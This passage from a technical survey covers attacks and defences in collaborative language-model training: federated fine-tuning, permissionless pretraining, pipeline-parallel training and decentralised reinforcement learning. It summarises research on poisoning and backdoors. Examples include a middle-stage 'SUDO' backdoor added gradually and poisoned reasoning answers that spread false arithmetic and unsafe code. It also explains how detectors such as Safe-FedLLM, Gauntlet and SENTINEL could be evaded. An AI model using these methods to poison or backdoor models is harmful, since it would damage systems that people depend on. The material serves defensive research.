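The example shows what goes wrong when honest clients have different data. *SpectralKrum* (2025) warns that Krum may mistake an attack near the centre for the honest consensus, and that trimmed mean allows changes that are small in each number but large in total. Krum's mathematical guarantee also weakens as honest updates spread out. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves a bound for a slight variant of Krum:

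$$\lVert u - \bar{u}_H \rVert^2 \le 6\left(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\right) V_H$$

Here $u$ is the chosen update, $\bar{u}_H$ is the average of the honest updates, and $V_H$ is their mean squared distance from that average. With 20 hospitals, three of them malicious, the multiplier is 7.3, so the chosen update could be 2.7 times as far from the honest average as a typical honest update. An update that far away could still do a lot of harm.

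Harmful updates also look ordinary for a reason specific to language models. Honest clients teach the model to answer questions directly and in detail, and Ye and colleagues point out that malicious clients teach much the same habit, but for dangerous questions. In a test with six honest and four malicious clients, the malicious updates did not form a separate group when compared by similarity, and Krum gave two honest clients zero weight.

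Tao and colleagues tested seven older rules on Llama 3.1 8B with 30% malicious clients. Multi-Krum had the highest safety score, 20.58, compared with 14.81 for plain FedAvg, which has no defence. Trimmed mean scored 11.35, which was worse than FedAvg.

However, the test conditions were unusually hard for these rules. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) notes that Krum's original guarantee requires at least $2f + 3$ updates per round to tolerate $f$ malicious clients. With only three updates per round, the guarantee does not cover even one malicious client. Three of the ten clients were malicious, and the coordinator drew three clients at random each round, so malicious clients formed the majority in 18% of rounds on average.

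Krum would have better conditions with the hospitals, since all 20 take part in every round and three malicious ones are well within its guarantee. The published scores do not show how much this would help. Older rules also did better in the same tests on another model, Qwen2.5-7B. One of them, DnC, removes updates that stand out along the main direction of variation, and it raised the safety score from 44.23 to 67.12.

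### How Safe-FedLLM weighs updates

Krum and FLAME compare updates with each other, whereas Safe-FedLLM compares them with examples of known attacks. Malicious and benign updates can overlap in overall distance but still differ consistently in a few respects, and a classifier trained on labelled examples can find those differences. This may explain why Tao and colleagues could separate the two groups when Ye and colleagues saw no clusters.

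The method has five steps:

1. Before federated training begins, the coordinator simulates honest and malicious clients and labels their LoRA updates.
2. From each update it takes only the changes to the $B$ matrices in the model's first layer, $B_t - B_0$, where $t$ counts local training steps. It joins these changes into one long vector and scales the vector to length 1, giving $\tilde{x}$. For the hospitals, the vector would contain 81,920 numbers, or 1.2% of the update.
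3. It trains a *probe*, a small classifier that uses logistic regression. The probe learns a list of multipliers $a$ and a constant $c$, and computes $s = \sigma(a^{\top}\tilde{x} + c)$. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the update is malicious.
4. During federated training, the coordinator uses the probe's scores to give each client $i$ a security factor $w_i$ between 0 and 1.
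5. It multiplies each client's usual weight in FedAvg by this factor:

$$W \leftarrow W + \sum_i \frac{n_i w_i}{\sum_j n_j w_j}\,\Delta W_i$$

$W$ is the shared weights, $\Delta W_i$ is client $i$'s update, and $n_i$ is the client's number of examples. The coordinator skips a round if its average security factor is below 0.2.

Tao and colleagues propose three ways to calculate the factor, which they call levels. They are alternatives, and each uses the probe differently.

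The *step level* checks the adapter after each of the client's ten local training steps and counts a step as malicious if the probe's score is at least 0.8. The factor is the share of steps that look benign, and older rounds gradually count for less. A client with nine malicious steps out of ten in its first round would get a factor of about 0.1.

The *client level* checks only the final update. It reduces the factor gently for moderate scores and more sharply for high ones, then averages the result over the rounds in which the client took part. A client that scores 1 in every round still has a factor of 0.13. In a round with two trusted clients, where all three have equal amounts of data, its influence would fall from 33% to about 6%.

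At the *shadow level*, each client trains a second adapter that never enters the shared model, so its updates remain comparable as the shared model changes. The probe checks this adapter's steps, and if a fraction $\rho$ of them look malicious, the factor is $(1-\rho)^7$. Two such steps out of ten reduce it to 0.21.

The table compares these levels with some of the older rules. All scores except those in the first row are MD-Judge scores on BeaverTails and LMSYS-Chat with 30% malicious clients.

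| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no malicious clients | 75.77 | 96.15 |
| FedAvg | 14.81 | 44.23 |
| Trimmed mean | 11.35 | 43.46 |
| FLAME | 18.46 | 61.15 |
| Multi-Krum | 20.58 | 59.04 |
| DnC | 16.92 | 67.12 |
| Safe-FedLLM, client level | 65.96 | 56.73 |
| Safe-FedLLM, step level | 76.35 | 58.46 |
| Safe-FedLLM, shadow level | 77.12 | 96.92 |

The shadow level restored safety to about what it was in training without attackers. In the Llama test, it flagged every malicious update and no honest ones. It also scored 75.38 when half the clients were malicious, a setting in which rules that rely on an honest majority have no guarantee. The second adapter doubled the reported memory use from 20.62 to 41.24 GB but added only 3% to training time.

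The other two levels were less consistent, and both did worse than DnC on Qwen. The step level also reduced Llama's helpfulness from 3.95 to 3.02 in the test with WildChat.

### What Safe-FedLLM's tests leave open

The probe needs labelled attack examples in advance. Tao and colleagues trained it on examples from the same datasets they later used for testing, although they excluded the clients' training examples. The probe may therefore have learned to distinguish BeaverTails from ordinary chats, which is easier than recognising harmful training in general. The hospitals would need a probe trained on medical notes, and they would have to guess what a malicious hospital might write. The probe could also flag an honest hospital with unusual patients.

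The step and shadow levels also rely on what clients report. The coordinator receives only the finished update, so the client must supply the adapter's state after each local step. A malicious hospital could send false states, or train its second adapter on harmless text while training the real one on harmful text. Only the client level checks the update that enters the average, and it had the lowest score of the three levels on both models in the table.

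The probe becomes less accurate as the shared model changes, so the step and client levels stop revising their factors after 20 rounds. A hospital could therefore behave honestly for those 20 rounds and keep its good factor while attacking during the remaining 80.

The coordinator must also limit the example counts that clients report. If two trusted hospitals report 8 notes each and a malicious hospital with a factor of 0.13 reports 80 instead of its actual 8, the malicious hospital's influence rises from about 6% to 40%. That is more than it would have had under FedAvg with an honest count. This problem did not arise in the experiments because all clients had 500 examples.

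An attacker who knows the probe may be able to evade it, because it checks only the first of 32 layers. In *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed that attackers can shape malicious LoRA matrices to look ordinary. One detector caught 1.2% of these matrices and two others caught none. They did not test this attack on Safe-FedLLM, and Tao and colleagues did not test Safe-FedLLM against attackers who adapt to the probe.

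Tao and colleagues acknowledge that clients must start their adapters from the same random numbers as the probe's training examples, and that a new base model may need a new probe. The hospitals can arrange both. The probe cannot work alongside secure aggregation, so the hospitals could instead run it inside an enclave that releases only the weighted average.

### Backdoors planted by clients

A backdoor is harder to find than a general loss of refusals because the model behaves normally until its input contains the trigger. For example, a malicious hospital could train the model to leave out drug allergies whenever a note contains a particular phrase. (A participant in pipeline-parallel training can plant backdoors too, by altering the stage it holds.)

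In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested five backdoor attacks on LoRA fine-tuning. Four of ten clients poisoned half of their training examples. In one task, the trigger made the model reply with an insult. With plain FedAvg, Llama 2 7B Chat gave the planted reply to between 44% and 92% of prompts containing the trigger, depending on the attack, but to no more than about 3% of other prompts.

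FLAME did little to help, and the trigger still worked on 49% to 88% of prompts. Across the five attacks, it caught an average of 19% of the malicious clients (the paper gives 15.94%, which does not match its own results) and excluded half of the honest ones. Malicious clients share a goal, so their updates resemble each other more than honest clients' updates do. Accepting updates because they are similar can therefore favour the attackers.

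FedGraph, the defence that the researchers propose, also looks at how the clients' similarities are arranged:

1. It links two clients if the cosine similarity of their updates is above 0.8. Cosine similarity measures how closely two updates point in the same direction, and 1 means exactly the same.
2. It describes each client by its position in the resulting network: how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to the rest.
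3. It groups clients with similar positions, keeps the majority group and gives the others zero weight.

On the insult task, FedGraph caught 95.5% of malicious clients, excluded 2.3% of honest ones and reduced the trigger's success to zero on Llama. It was less reliable with fewer attackers. With one malicious client, it caught that client only 30% to 40% of the time, since there was no other attacker for the client to resemble. The trigger still rarely worked, partly because most attacks were weak when only one client carried them out. With three malicious clients, one attack succeeded on 34% of prompts, about as often as with no defence.

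Attackers who deliberately made their updates differ might also avoid the links that FedGraph relies on. FedGraph's effect on the model's usefulness is also uncertain. The reported perplexities are 353 with FedGraph and more than 250,000 with FedAvg, both far above those of a working language model, so the comparison is little evidence of how well the defended model writes.

Differential privacy can also block backdoors because it limits each client's influence. In the same experiments, noise at $\varepsilon = 3$ reduced the success of all five attacks to zero, but the model then produced nonsense.

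### Poisoned text at honest hospitals

A backdoor can enter the model without a malicious participant. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, assumed that every client was honest but had unknowingly collected some poisoned examples from outside sources. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models with LoRA across ten clients. The trigger worked between 93% and 99.5% of the time when 10% of the training data was poisoned, and more than 70% of the time when only 2% was.

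The trigger could be an ordinary word such as "Firstly". Zhao and colleagues also mention distinctive formats in medical records. If the hospitals all bought the same example notes from one supplier, a single poisoned source could affect every update.

Krum and FreqFed, a rule that compares the updates' low-frequency patterns, kept the trigger's success near zero as long as fewer than half the clients had poisoned data. Both reduced ordinary accuracy by 1% to 2%. Krum probably did better here than in Tao and colleagues' tests because the clients' honest data came from the same distribution. Both rules failed once most clients had poisoned data, because poisoned updates were then the norm.

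The coordinator cannot reliably solve this problem by comparing hospitals. Each hospital needs to check its own training text, especially text from outside suppliers, and record where it came from. If a backdoor appears later, the hospitals can then look for sources they share.

### Safety training after aggregation

The coordinator can also repair the shared model without finding out who damaged it. After the last round, Ye and colleagues trained the averaged adapter for another 500 steps on 1,000 examples. Some examples paired dangerous requests with safe answers. Others paired ordinary requests with helpful answers so that the model would not learn to refuse everything.

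They tried three sources for these examples. The scores below come from the test with BeaverTails and LMSYS-Chat.

| Model | MD-Judge | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without an attack | 66.15 | 4.19 |
| After the attack | 25.96 | 4.14 |
| Repaired with an existing dataset | 44.23 | 4.11 |
| Repaired with examples from another language model | 84.23 | 4.23 |
| Repaired with examples the damaged model wrote itself | 72.88 | 3.73 |

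The second source made the model safer than training without an attack did, with no loss of helpfulness. This type of repair also works with secure aggregation, because the coordinator needs only the averaged adapter.

Li, Ngai and colleagues found that safety training had a larger drawback. It cut the attack's success rate below 10% but significantly reduced accuracy on the tasks the clients had trained for. Their datasets included medical exam questions, so this result may be more relevant to the hospitals than a general helpfulness score. The hospitals should compare the accuracy of discharge summaries before and after the repair.

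Newer repair methods are designed to use less computation. *Q-realign* (2026) restores refusals while compressing the model's weights to fewer bits, and takes 40 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model on one consumer graphics card. *TRACE* (2026) learns a correction in advance from a simulated case of harmful fine-tuning, then applies it to other models fine-tuned from the same base. Both are intended for models that one organisation fine-tunes, so the hospitals would have to test the methods on a federated model first.

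Safety training may leave a backdoor in place, because its examples are unlikely to contain the trigger. One of the five attacks that Chen, Xu and colleagues tested comes from 2024 research on backdoors that persist through safety training. The hospitals should therefore keep the adapter from every round. If they later discover a backdoor, they can test the saved adapters with the trigger and restart from the last one that does not respond to it.

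## Checking untrusted machines in large training runs

When strangers lend graphics cards to an open training run, the organisers need to know whether each machine did its assigned work. They could find out by repeating all the work on other machines, but that would use half the computing power, so they look for evidence that takes less computation to obtain.

Checks that require less computation catch most missing, stale or badly corrupted work. They offer little protection against a participant who does useful work and plants a backdoor alongside it, because the backdoor barely changes the usual measures of training progress. Repeating the participant's calculations could expose the tampering, but only if the checker repeats the affected ones.

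### How Gauntlet scores updates

Lidin and colleagues let anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre processors join the Covenant-72B run without asking permission. At least 70 participants helped train the 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates each round and 16.9 had theirs included, with a maximum of 20.

Each participant trained alone for 20 minutes per round. Repeating one participant's round would tie up eight more B200s for another 20 minutes, so the run relied on a cheaper filter called Gauntlet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, first used it to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters. A party called the validator downloads the updates and combines four kinds of evidence:

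1. *Loss before and after.* The validator measures the loss $L$ on a small random sample $D$ of training text, applies a scaled-down version of one participant's update $\Delta_p$ to the shared weights $\theta$, and measures again:

$$\text{LossScore}_p = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta \Delta_p, D)$$

A positive score means the update improved the model. The factor $\beta$ is smaller than the learning rate because a single participant's update is noisier than the average of many.

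2. *A persistent ranking.* Loss scores vary too much between rounds for a direct comparison. The validator therefore ranks only the participants it tests in the same round, and uses their places to adjust a long-term rating, much as game results adjust a player's rating.
3. *Assigned against unassigned text.* Each participant must train on a particular part of the data. Suppose an update lowers the loss from 3.000 to 2.990 on that part and from 3.000 to 2.994 on other text. The larger gain on the assigned part suggests that the participant trained on it, so the validator records +1. A smaller gain would count as −1. A running average of these results, $\mu$, stays above zero for participants who do their own work.
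4. *Quick checks.* The update must arrive on time and in the right format. The participant also sends a few of its current weights, which must be within about three update steps of the validator's. Each failure multiplies $\mu$ by 0.75, so five in a row reduce it to 24% of its earlier value.

The final score is the rating multiplied by $\mu$. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the 15 highest-scoring participants had equal weight in the average.

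The comparison of assigned and unassigned text is meant to stop copying. Participants post their updates where everyone can read them, so a free-rider could download someone else's and submit it as its own. A copied update should improve the model no more on the free-rider's assigned text than on any other text, which keeps $\mu$ near zero. Payments in blockchain tokens grow with the square of the gap between a participant's score and the lowest score, so someone with ten processors earns more by running one strong participant than ten weak ones.

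Scaling prevents one huge update from dominating the average. Suppose 16 updates have length 1 and another has length 50. In a plain average, the long update would supply about three-quarters of the total length. Covenant-72B scaled each update relative to the median length, which would cut that update's share to about 6%. This limits how far one participant can push the model in a round, but the participant can still choose the direction.

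### The validator and the limits of a loss test

Gauntlet runs on Bittensor, a blockchain whose validators must put tokens at risk. Several validators can score participants, and the blockchain combines their scores to set payments. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, however, the validator with the largest stake decided alone whose updates entered the model, and also supplied the checkpoints from which newcomers started. The account of Covenant-72B likewise describes a single validator choosing the contributors, but does not name its operator. A run that anyone may join can still depend on one trusted party, who could fill the average with accomplices' updates.

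Even an honest validator would probably miss a backdoor that leaves the loss unchanged, because the validator tests updates on random training text, which almost never contains the attacker's trigger. An attacker could train properly on the assigned text and mix in some poisoned examples. The update would still lower the loss, especially on the assigned text, so the attacker would keep a good score and earn tokens. Averaging with other participants' updates would dilute the backdoor, but the attacker could repeat it in every round or register as several participants.

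Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that Gauntlet may fail to detect some malicious participants, and that a single bad update can do damage before the participant's score falls. Sampling adds to this problem because the validators in their run could compare only five participants per round, so most of the 15 updates averaged in a round had no loss test in that round.

Covenant-72B produced a working model that answered 67.1% of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. This result rules out serious disruption of training, but a model with a backdoor could have scored the same.

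### Why averaging rules do not fit a pipeline

Robust aggregation rules such as Krum compare several updates to the same weights, but the machines in one pipeline stage process different texts and send each result to the next stage. The next stage needs each text's activations separately, so an average of the activations for a news article and a recipe would be useless for both.

A corrupted result also affects every later stage. Honest machines that receive bad activations produce abnormal ones, so a naive detector may flag those machines instead of the attacker.

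Robust aggregation is still useful in a pipeline, because machines with copies of the same stage periodically average their gradients or weights. It can protect this averaging, but not the activations and gradients that travel between stages. To protect those, Lu and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a second worker repeat each worker's computation. According to Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) in *SENTINEL*, this halves training speed, from 12,966 to 6,483 tokens per second.

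### Running averages between the stages

SENTINEL avoids the duplicate work by checking whether a worker's output looks normal. All traffic between two stages passes through a trusted machine called a verifier, which needs no graphics card. The verifier keeps a running average of the activations that the stage produces:

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\bar h_t$$

Here $\bar h_t$ is the average over the stage's workers at step $t$, and $\beta$ is 0.9, so a tenth of the reference comes from the newest step. The verifier keeps a similar average for gradients, with $\beta = 0.8$. These averages only show what typical output looks like at that point in training and never enter the model's forward calculation.

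For every message, the verifier calculates four kinds of distance from the running average, such as the mean absolute difference and the share of numbers with the opposite sign. It flags the worker if any of these distances is abnormal. To set the limits, it looks at the distances of recent normal messages and finds their median $q_2$ and their quartiles $q_1$ and $q_3$. It flags a distance $\Gamma$ when

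$$|\Gamma - q_2| \ge k\,(q_3 - q_1)$$

Suppose the median is 0.20, the quartiles are 0.18 and 0.22, and $k$ is at its starting value of 1.5. The verifier flags any distance of 0.14 or less, or 0.26 or more. It adjusts $k$ during training to keep the false alarm rate below a chosen level, such as 1%.

A worker is banned after five mild violations, but 100 clean steps in a row remove one violation from its count. A worker whose distance is 100 times over the limit is removed immediately. When a verifier flags a message, it also notifies the verifiers downstream so that they do not penalize honest workers for the message's effects. During the backward pass, the affected workers receive the stored average gradient in place of a real one and can continue training.

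### What SENTINEL caught and missed

Dolatabadi and colleagues trained a Llama-style model with 600 million parameters on 128 workers, split into 16 stages of eight. Two workers in each stage were malicious. The table shows some of the results. Lower loss is better, and an F1 score of 100% would mean that SENTINEL caught every attacker and banned no honest worker.

| Attack | Final loss without SENTINEL | Final loss with SENTINEL | F1 score |
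|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.82 | 3.82 | – |
| Send zeros instead of activations | 11.76 | 3.81 | 100% |
| Send activations from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 3.84 | 94% |
| Hide noise within the normal range of activations | 7.68 | 3.83 | 100% |
| Send gradients from 100 steps earlier | 10.16 | 3.83 | 100% |
| Reverse the gradients | 3.89 | 3.89 | 0% |
| Flip the sign of 1% of gradient values | 3.98 | 3.99 | 0% |

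The attack with zeros destroyed the model, leaving it with a loss of 11.76, the same as a model that gives every token in Llama 3's vocabulary equal probability. SENTINEL prevented this damage and banned the attackers after about six steps.

SENTINEL missed all the gradient attacks in the last two rows. Across more than 75 combinations of attack and setting, Dolatabadi and colleagues found that the attacks it missed tended to be the least harmful. They also proved, for a simplified version with a fixed limit, that undetected tampering can shift the final result only by an amount proportional to that limit. Even a limited effect can matter, though, since a loss of 3.99 instead of 3.82 makes the model's perplexity about 19% higher.

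Larger tests gave mixed results. With 256 workers, of whom 37.5% were malicious, SENTINEL caught every attacker that sent random numbers but only 26% of those that added noise to their real activations. On a model with 1.2 billion parameters, nearly two-thirds of the workers it flagged for sending old activations were honest. On the largest model, which had about 4 billion parameters and ran on 176 workers, 95% of the flagged workers were malicious, but 31% of attackers went undetected. The final loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without attackers.

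SENTINEL also caught an attacker that knew the method and kept its own running average to make its messages look normal. This is better evidence than most defences against sabotage have, but Dolatabadi and colleagues tested only one such strategy and caution that others might succeed.

### The honest machines SENTINEL needs

The design assumes that the verifiers are trustworthy and that honest parties run the first and last stages, which handle the text and compute the loss. It also needs a warm-up period with only honest workers, which took 1,000 of the 5,000 steps in the main tests. The organisers can meet these conditions if they own some of the machines, but everyone must then trust a central operator.

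It is harder to guarantee that fewer than half of the workers in every stage are malicious, which is also required. In the main tests, each stage had exactly two attackers among its eight workers. If an attacker instead owned a quarter of all 128 machines and the organisers assigned machines to stages at random, about 91% of assignments would break this requirement by putting four or more malicious workers in at least one stage.

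Larger stages make random assignment safer. With $p$ stages of $d$ workers each, Dolatabadi and colleagues show that every stage keeps an honest majority with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$ if the number of malicious workers $b$ satisfies

$$b \le \frac{dp}{2} - p\sqrt{\frac{d}{2}\ln\frac{p}{\epsilon}}$$

For 16 stages with eight workers each and a 5% risk, the right-hand side of the formula is negative, so it gives no guarantee. With 100 workers per stage, the formula allows 528 malicious workers out of 1,600, or about a third.

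### A backdoor from one middle stage

SENTINEL looks for attacks that disrupt training. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) showed that a participant with one middle stage of the model can plant a backdoor without disrupting training. This participant controls only a quarter of the model and never sees the text or the finished answers.

They split Llama 3.2 1B Instruct into four stages of four layers and gave the attacker the second one. The other participants wanted to fine-tune the model on conversations about finance. The attack had two parts:

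1. Before the joint training, the attacker took the public base model and froze all the layers outside its own stage. It trained its stage to answer dangerous requests when the prompt ended with the word "SUDO", and to refuse them otherwise. The difference between the new weights and the original ones gave the direction of the backdoor.
2. During the joint training, the attacker did its normal work. Every 25 steps it also added a tenth of that difference to its weights, until it had added the whole difference in ten small steps.

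With the trigger, the share of safe responses to dangerous requests fell from 80% to 6%. The loss on unseen finance conversations hardly changed, so the other participants would have had no reason to suspect an attack. After safety training, the trigger still worked on more than 60% of dangerous requests. When the attacker added the whole difference at once instead of slowly, the backdoor was more noticeable and safety training removed it.

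Ersoy and colleagues tested only that safety training as a defence, and they leave others to future work. Dolatabadi and colleagues list backdoors among the threats outside SENTINEL's scope. SENTINEL's running averages might miss this backdoor because the weights change gradually and the model behaves almost normally on text without the trigger. The attack may be weaker in a larger run with many copies of the attacker's stage, because averaging the copies would dilute the attacker's changes. In Ersoy and colleagues' experiment, the attacker held the only copy.

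The attacker must know the base model and which layers it will hold. Both are easy to find out when a group fine-tunes a public model, but pretraining starts from random weights, so the attacker has no finished base model on which to prepare the backdoor.

### How Pluralis-8B admitted its contributors

Pluralis Research, the company behind SENTINEL, ran an open pipeline in May and June 2026. Over 40 days, 330 contributor nodes helped train Pluralis-8B, with about 60 connected at a time. Avraham and colleagues describe checks on who could join and what each machine was allowed to do.

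A central service called the Authorizer admitted the nodes. It applied four kinds of check:

- The machine needed a graphics card from an approved list with at least 24 GB of memory, 80 GB of ordinary memory, a download speed of 200 megabits per second, and a network delay of no more than 80 milliseconds.
- It had to run an unmodified copy of the training software.
- Other nodes had to be able to reach it.
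- Its owner had to log in, so that Pluralis could later exclude a machine or everything belonging to that account.

An admitted node received a signed credential, much like the hospitals' certificates. Other nodes checked this credential each time they connected, without contacting the Authorizer. Credentials expired quickly, so Pluralis could remove a node by not renewing its credential.

The Authorizer also assigned each node's stage. New nodes spent about 500 steps catching up, during which their weights did not count in the averages. A separate monitor compared the active nodes with the admission records and checked that each was serving its assigned stage.

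Pluralis kept the most sensitive work for itself. It ran the first and last stages, and only its own machines trained the model for the first 5,000 steps. When weights were averaged across copies of a stage, contributors sent theirs to Pluralis's machines, which computed the average and sent it back. These arrangements match several of SENTINEL's assumptions but do not guarantee an honest majority, because each of the five middle stages had four Pluralis machines and about 12 from contributors.

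These checks establish who a participant is and whether its machine is fast enough, but not whether the activations it returns are correct. The software check applies when a node joins, and the owner still controls the machine afterwards. Nodes also shut themselves down after certain errors, such as invalid gradients, but a malicious owner could remove that rule. The averaging gives more weight to workers that report processing more text, so a dishonest worker might gain influence by overstating how much it processed, much as a hospital could under FedAvg.

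The run ended with a loss of 2.41 after 500 billion tokens. Its loss stayed close to that of a comparison run on a conventional cluster for as long as Pluralis kept the comparison going. This shows that the system coped with slow and unreliable machines, which joined 669 times and left 607 times. It is little evidence of resistance to sabotage, because nobody knows whether any contributor attempted it. The Authorizer rejected more than 3.3 million join requests, 89% of them because the run was full. Modified software, outdated software, unreachable machines and invalid access tokens together accounted for less than 0.5% of rejections.

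### Poisoned answers in reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers often improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. This suits volunteers because they can exchange written answers instead of large updates, but an attacker can also influence other participants' models by writing answers.

A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). A model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a simple rule gives each answer a reward $r_i$, typically 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method then calculates how much better each answer did than the rest of its group:

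$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If three of 12 answers are right, each right answer gets $\hat A = 1.73$ and each wrong answer gets −0.58. Training then makes every token in a right answer more likely, including tokens that didn't help make it right.

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, exploited this weakness. Their attacker submits answers with the right final result and hides unwanted content in the reasoning. In most tests, four copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained together, and one of them was malicious. They tried four attacks, and measured how the honest models' own answers changed over 100 rounds of training:

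- *Irrelevant text.* The attacker began its reasoning with the phrase "Hail to the Thief". Within 40 rounds, almost all of the honest models' answers contained it.
- *False arithmetic.* The attacker claimed that 2 and 2 make 5 in solutions that otherwise worked. About 90% of the honest models' relevant answers then made the same mistake.
- *Unsafe code.* The attacker's programs loaded a software library that an attacker could own. More than half of the honest models' programs came to load it too.
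- *Long answers.* The attacker asked the model each question 80 times and submitted the longest correct answer. The honest models' answers more than doubled in length, which would make the finished model more expensive to run.

The attacker does not need to know the correct answers. In further tests of the irrelevant-text and long-answer attacks, the attacker generated several solutions and treated the most common result as correct, and the attacks worked about as well. How the participants divide the questions matters more. If everyone answers the same questions, the attack fails when only a very small share of the answers is malicious, but if each participant picks its own questions and writes all the answers to them, even a small share of malicious participants can succeed.

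### Two filters for submitted answers

Blagoev and colleagues tested two defences, one of which requires all participants to hold identical models. Each participant runs a submitted answer through its own copy and checks whether every token was among the 50 most likely at that point. This check stopped the irrelevant phrase and the unsafe code. It did not stop the false arithmetic, apparently because "5" is a likely enough continuation of "2 + 2 =". It also did not stop the long answers, which the model had written itself.

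The other defence uses a separate model with 14 billion parameters to judge each answer and cancel the reward if it finds anything malicious. This also stopped the irrelevant phrase and the unsafe code. The false arithmetic spread for the first 50 rounds, after which the honest models unlearned it. The long answers again got past the defence, and Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit for each kind of task.

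| Attack | Check against the 50 likeliest tokens | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text | Stopped | Stopped |
| False arithmetic | Not stopped | Stopped after about 50 rounds |
| Unsafe code | Stopped | Stopped |
| Long answers | Not stopped | Not stopped |

The judge can also reject honest work. In a separate test, it accepted only about 75% of good solutions from the maths dataset. A larger judge with 32 billion parameters accepted 96% of them, but let through 37% of the answers with the irrelevant phrase, compared with 4% for the smaller judge. None of the attackers tried to get around these defences, for example by adding text meant to make the judge approve an answer.

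A stricter check would ask whether the shared model really wrote the answer. If participants publish the random seed they used and their machines calculate identically, anyone can generate the answer again and compare the two. An attacker could then no longer insert a phrase or pick the longest of 80 attempts. (TOPLOC, a method for verifying which model produced an answer, compares compact records of activations and tolerates small differences between machines.)

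### Settling disputes by recomputing one operation

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies exact recomputation to training itself. A client gives the same job to two or more providers and compares their results. If the results differ, a referee finds out who is wrong. The referee can be an ordinary computer that is far too small to train the model. As long as one provider is honest, the client gets the correct result.

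The method relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if any number in the data changes. Suppose two providers disagree after 8,000 training steps:

1. Each provider sends the referee hashes of 20 saved checkpoints, one for every 400 steps. The referee finds the first checkpoint at which the hashes differ. The error must lie in the 400 steps before it.
2. The providers repeat those 400 steps and save a checkpoint every 20 steps. The referee finds the first difference again, and the providers repeat the 20 steps it points to, saving every one. This identifies a single step. Each provider has repeated 420 steps, or about 5% of the job.
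3. A training step consists of many operations, such as matrix multiplications. Each provider sends hashes of every operation's inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation for which the inputs match but the outputs do not.
4. The referee carries out that one operation and rejects the provider whose output was wrong.

For the hospitals' 8-billion-parameter model, one checkpoint of the weights takes up 32 GB at 32 bits per number, so 20 checkpoints need 640 GB. The optimiser's state takes up twice as much space as the weights. Arun and colleagues found that hashing the weights and the optimiser's state takes about 15 seconds for a model of this size.

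The comparison works only if honest providers get exactly the same numbers, and on ordinary graphics cards they often don't. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if the machine adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. Different cards add numbers in different orders, so two honest providers could get different results.

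Arun and colleagues' software library, RepOps, fixes the order of floating-point operations on every GPU. It slowed large matrix multiplications by less than 30%, but training and running a 1-billion-parameter Llama model each took about 60% longer. At that rate, having two providers do the same training run takes about 3.2 times the computation of one ordinary run. A cryptographic proof of correct training needs no second provider, but it requires at least 10,000 times as much computation as the training itself. Proving one training step of a 125-million-parameter network took about 15 minutes.

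Verde offers no protection if all the providers are dishonest. If they return the same wrong result, the referee has no dispute to settle. If they return different wrong results, the referee still accepts one of them. A client who hires two providers therefore needs some assurance that they do not belong to the same owner.

Verde and Gauntlet also suit different kinds of run. Verde needs a fixed list of calculations, whereas Gauntlet lets participants change their methods and rewards those who train on more data than the organisers asked for. An exact check would therefore fail an honest Gauntlet participant who improved on the instructions.

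### How many steps to recheck

A cheaper approach is to repeat only a random sample of the work. If a checker repeats a share $q$ of all steps and an attacker corrupts $n$ of them, the probability of catching at least one is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

With 1% of steps rechecked, an attacker who corrupts 100 steps gets caught with a probability of 63%.

| Share of steps rechecked | 10 corrupted steps | 100 corrupted steps | 300 corrupted steps |
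|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 25% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |

Spot checks are therefore effective against a free-rider who skips work throughout a run, but weak against someone who tampers rarely. Ersoy and colleagues' attacker altered its weights only ten times. Rechecking 1% of its steps would have had about a 10% chance of catching it, and a 95% chance would have required rechecking 26%. In principle, recomputation can detect this backdoor even though the loss does not change, because an honest copy of the stage would end the step with different weights.

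These figures assume the attacker cannot predict which steps the checker will repeat. The checker also needs the worker's exact starting point, including its text, weights and optimiser state. If the machines get slightly different results from the same inputs, the checker must allow for small differences, and an attacker can hide changes within that allowance.

Random checks can also come too late. Dolatabadi and colleagues rejected them for SENTINEL because some attacks ruin training within a few steps, before a check is likely to happen. Organisers who use random checks need a checkpoint from before the damage, and have to discard all the work done after it.

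If a run pays its participants, the organisers can make up for a low checking rate by requiring deposits. If cheating on a step saves a participant one cent and the organisers recheck 1% of steps, a deposit of more than one dollar makes cheating unprofitable on average. This deters free-riders, but not a saboteur who is willing to lose the money.

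## Preventing participants from copying the whole model

Checks for bad work do not stop a participant who does everything correctly but keeps a copy of the weights. The 20 hospitals can ignore this risk because their base model is public. The risk matters to a company that wants hospitals to help tune its private model, and to volunteers who hope to sell access to a model they trained together, because anyone with a leaked copy could offer the same service.

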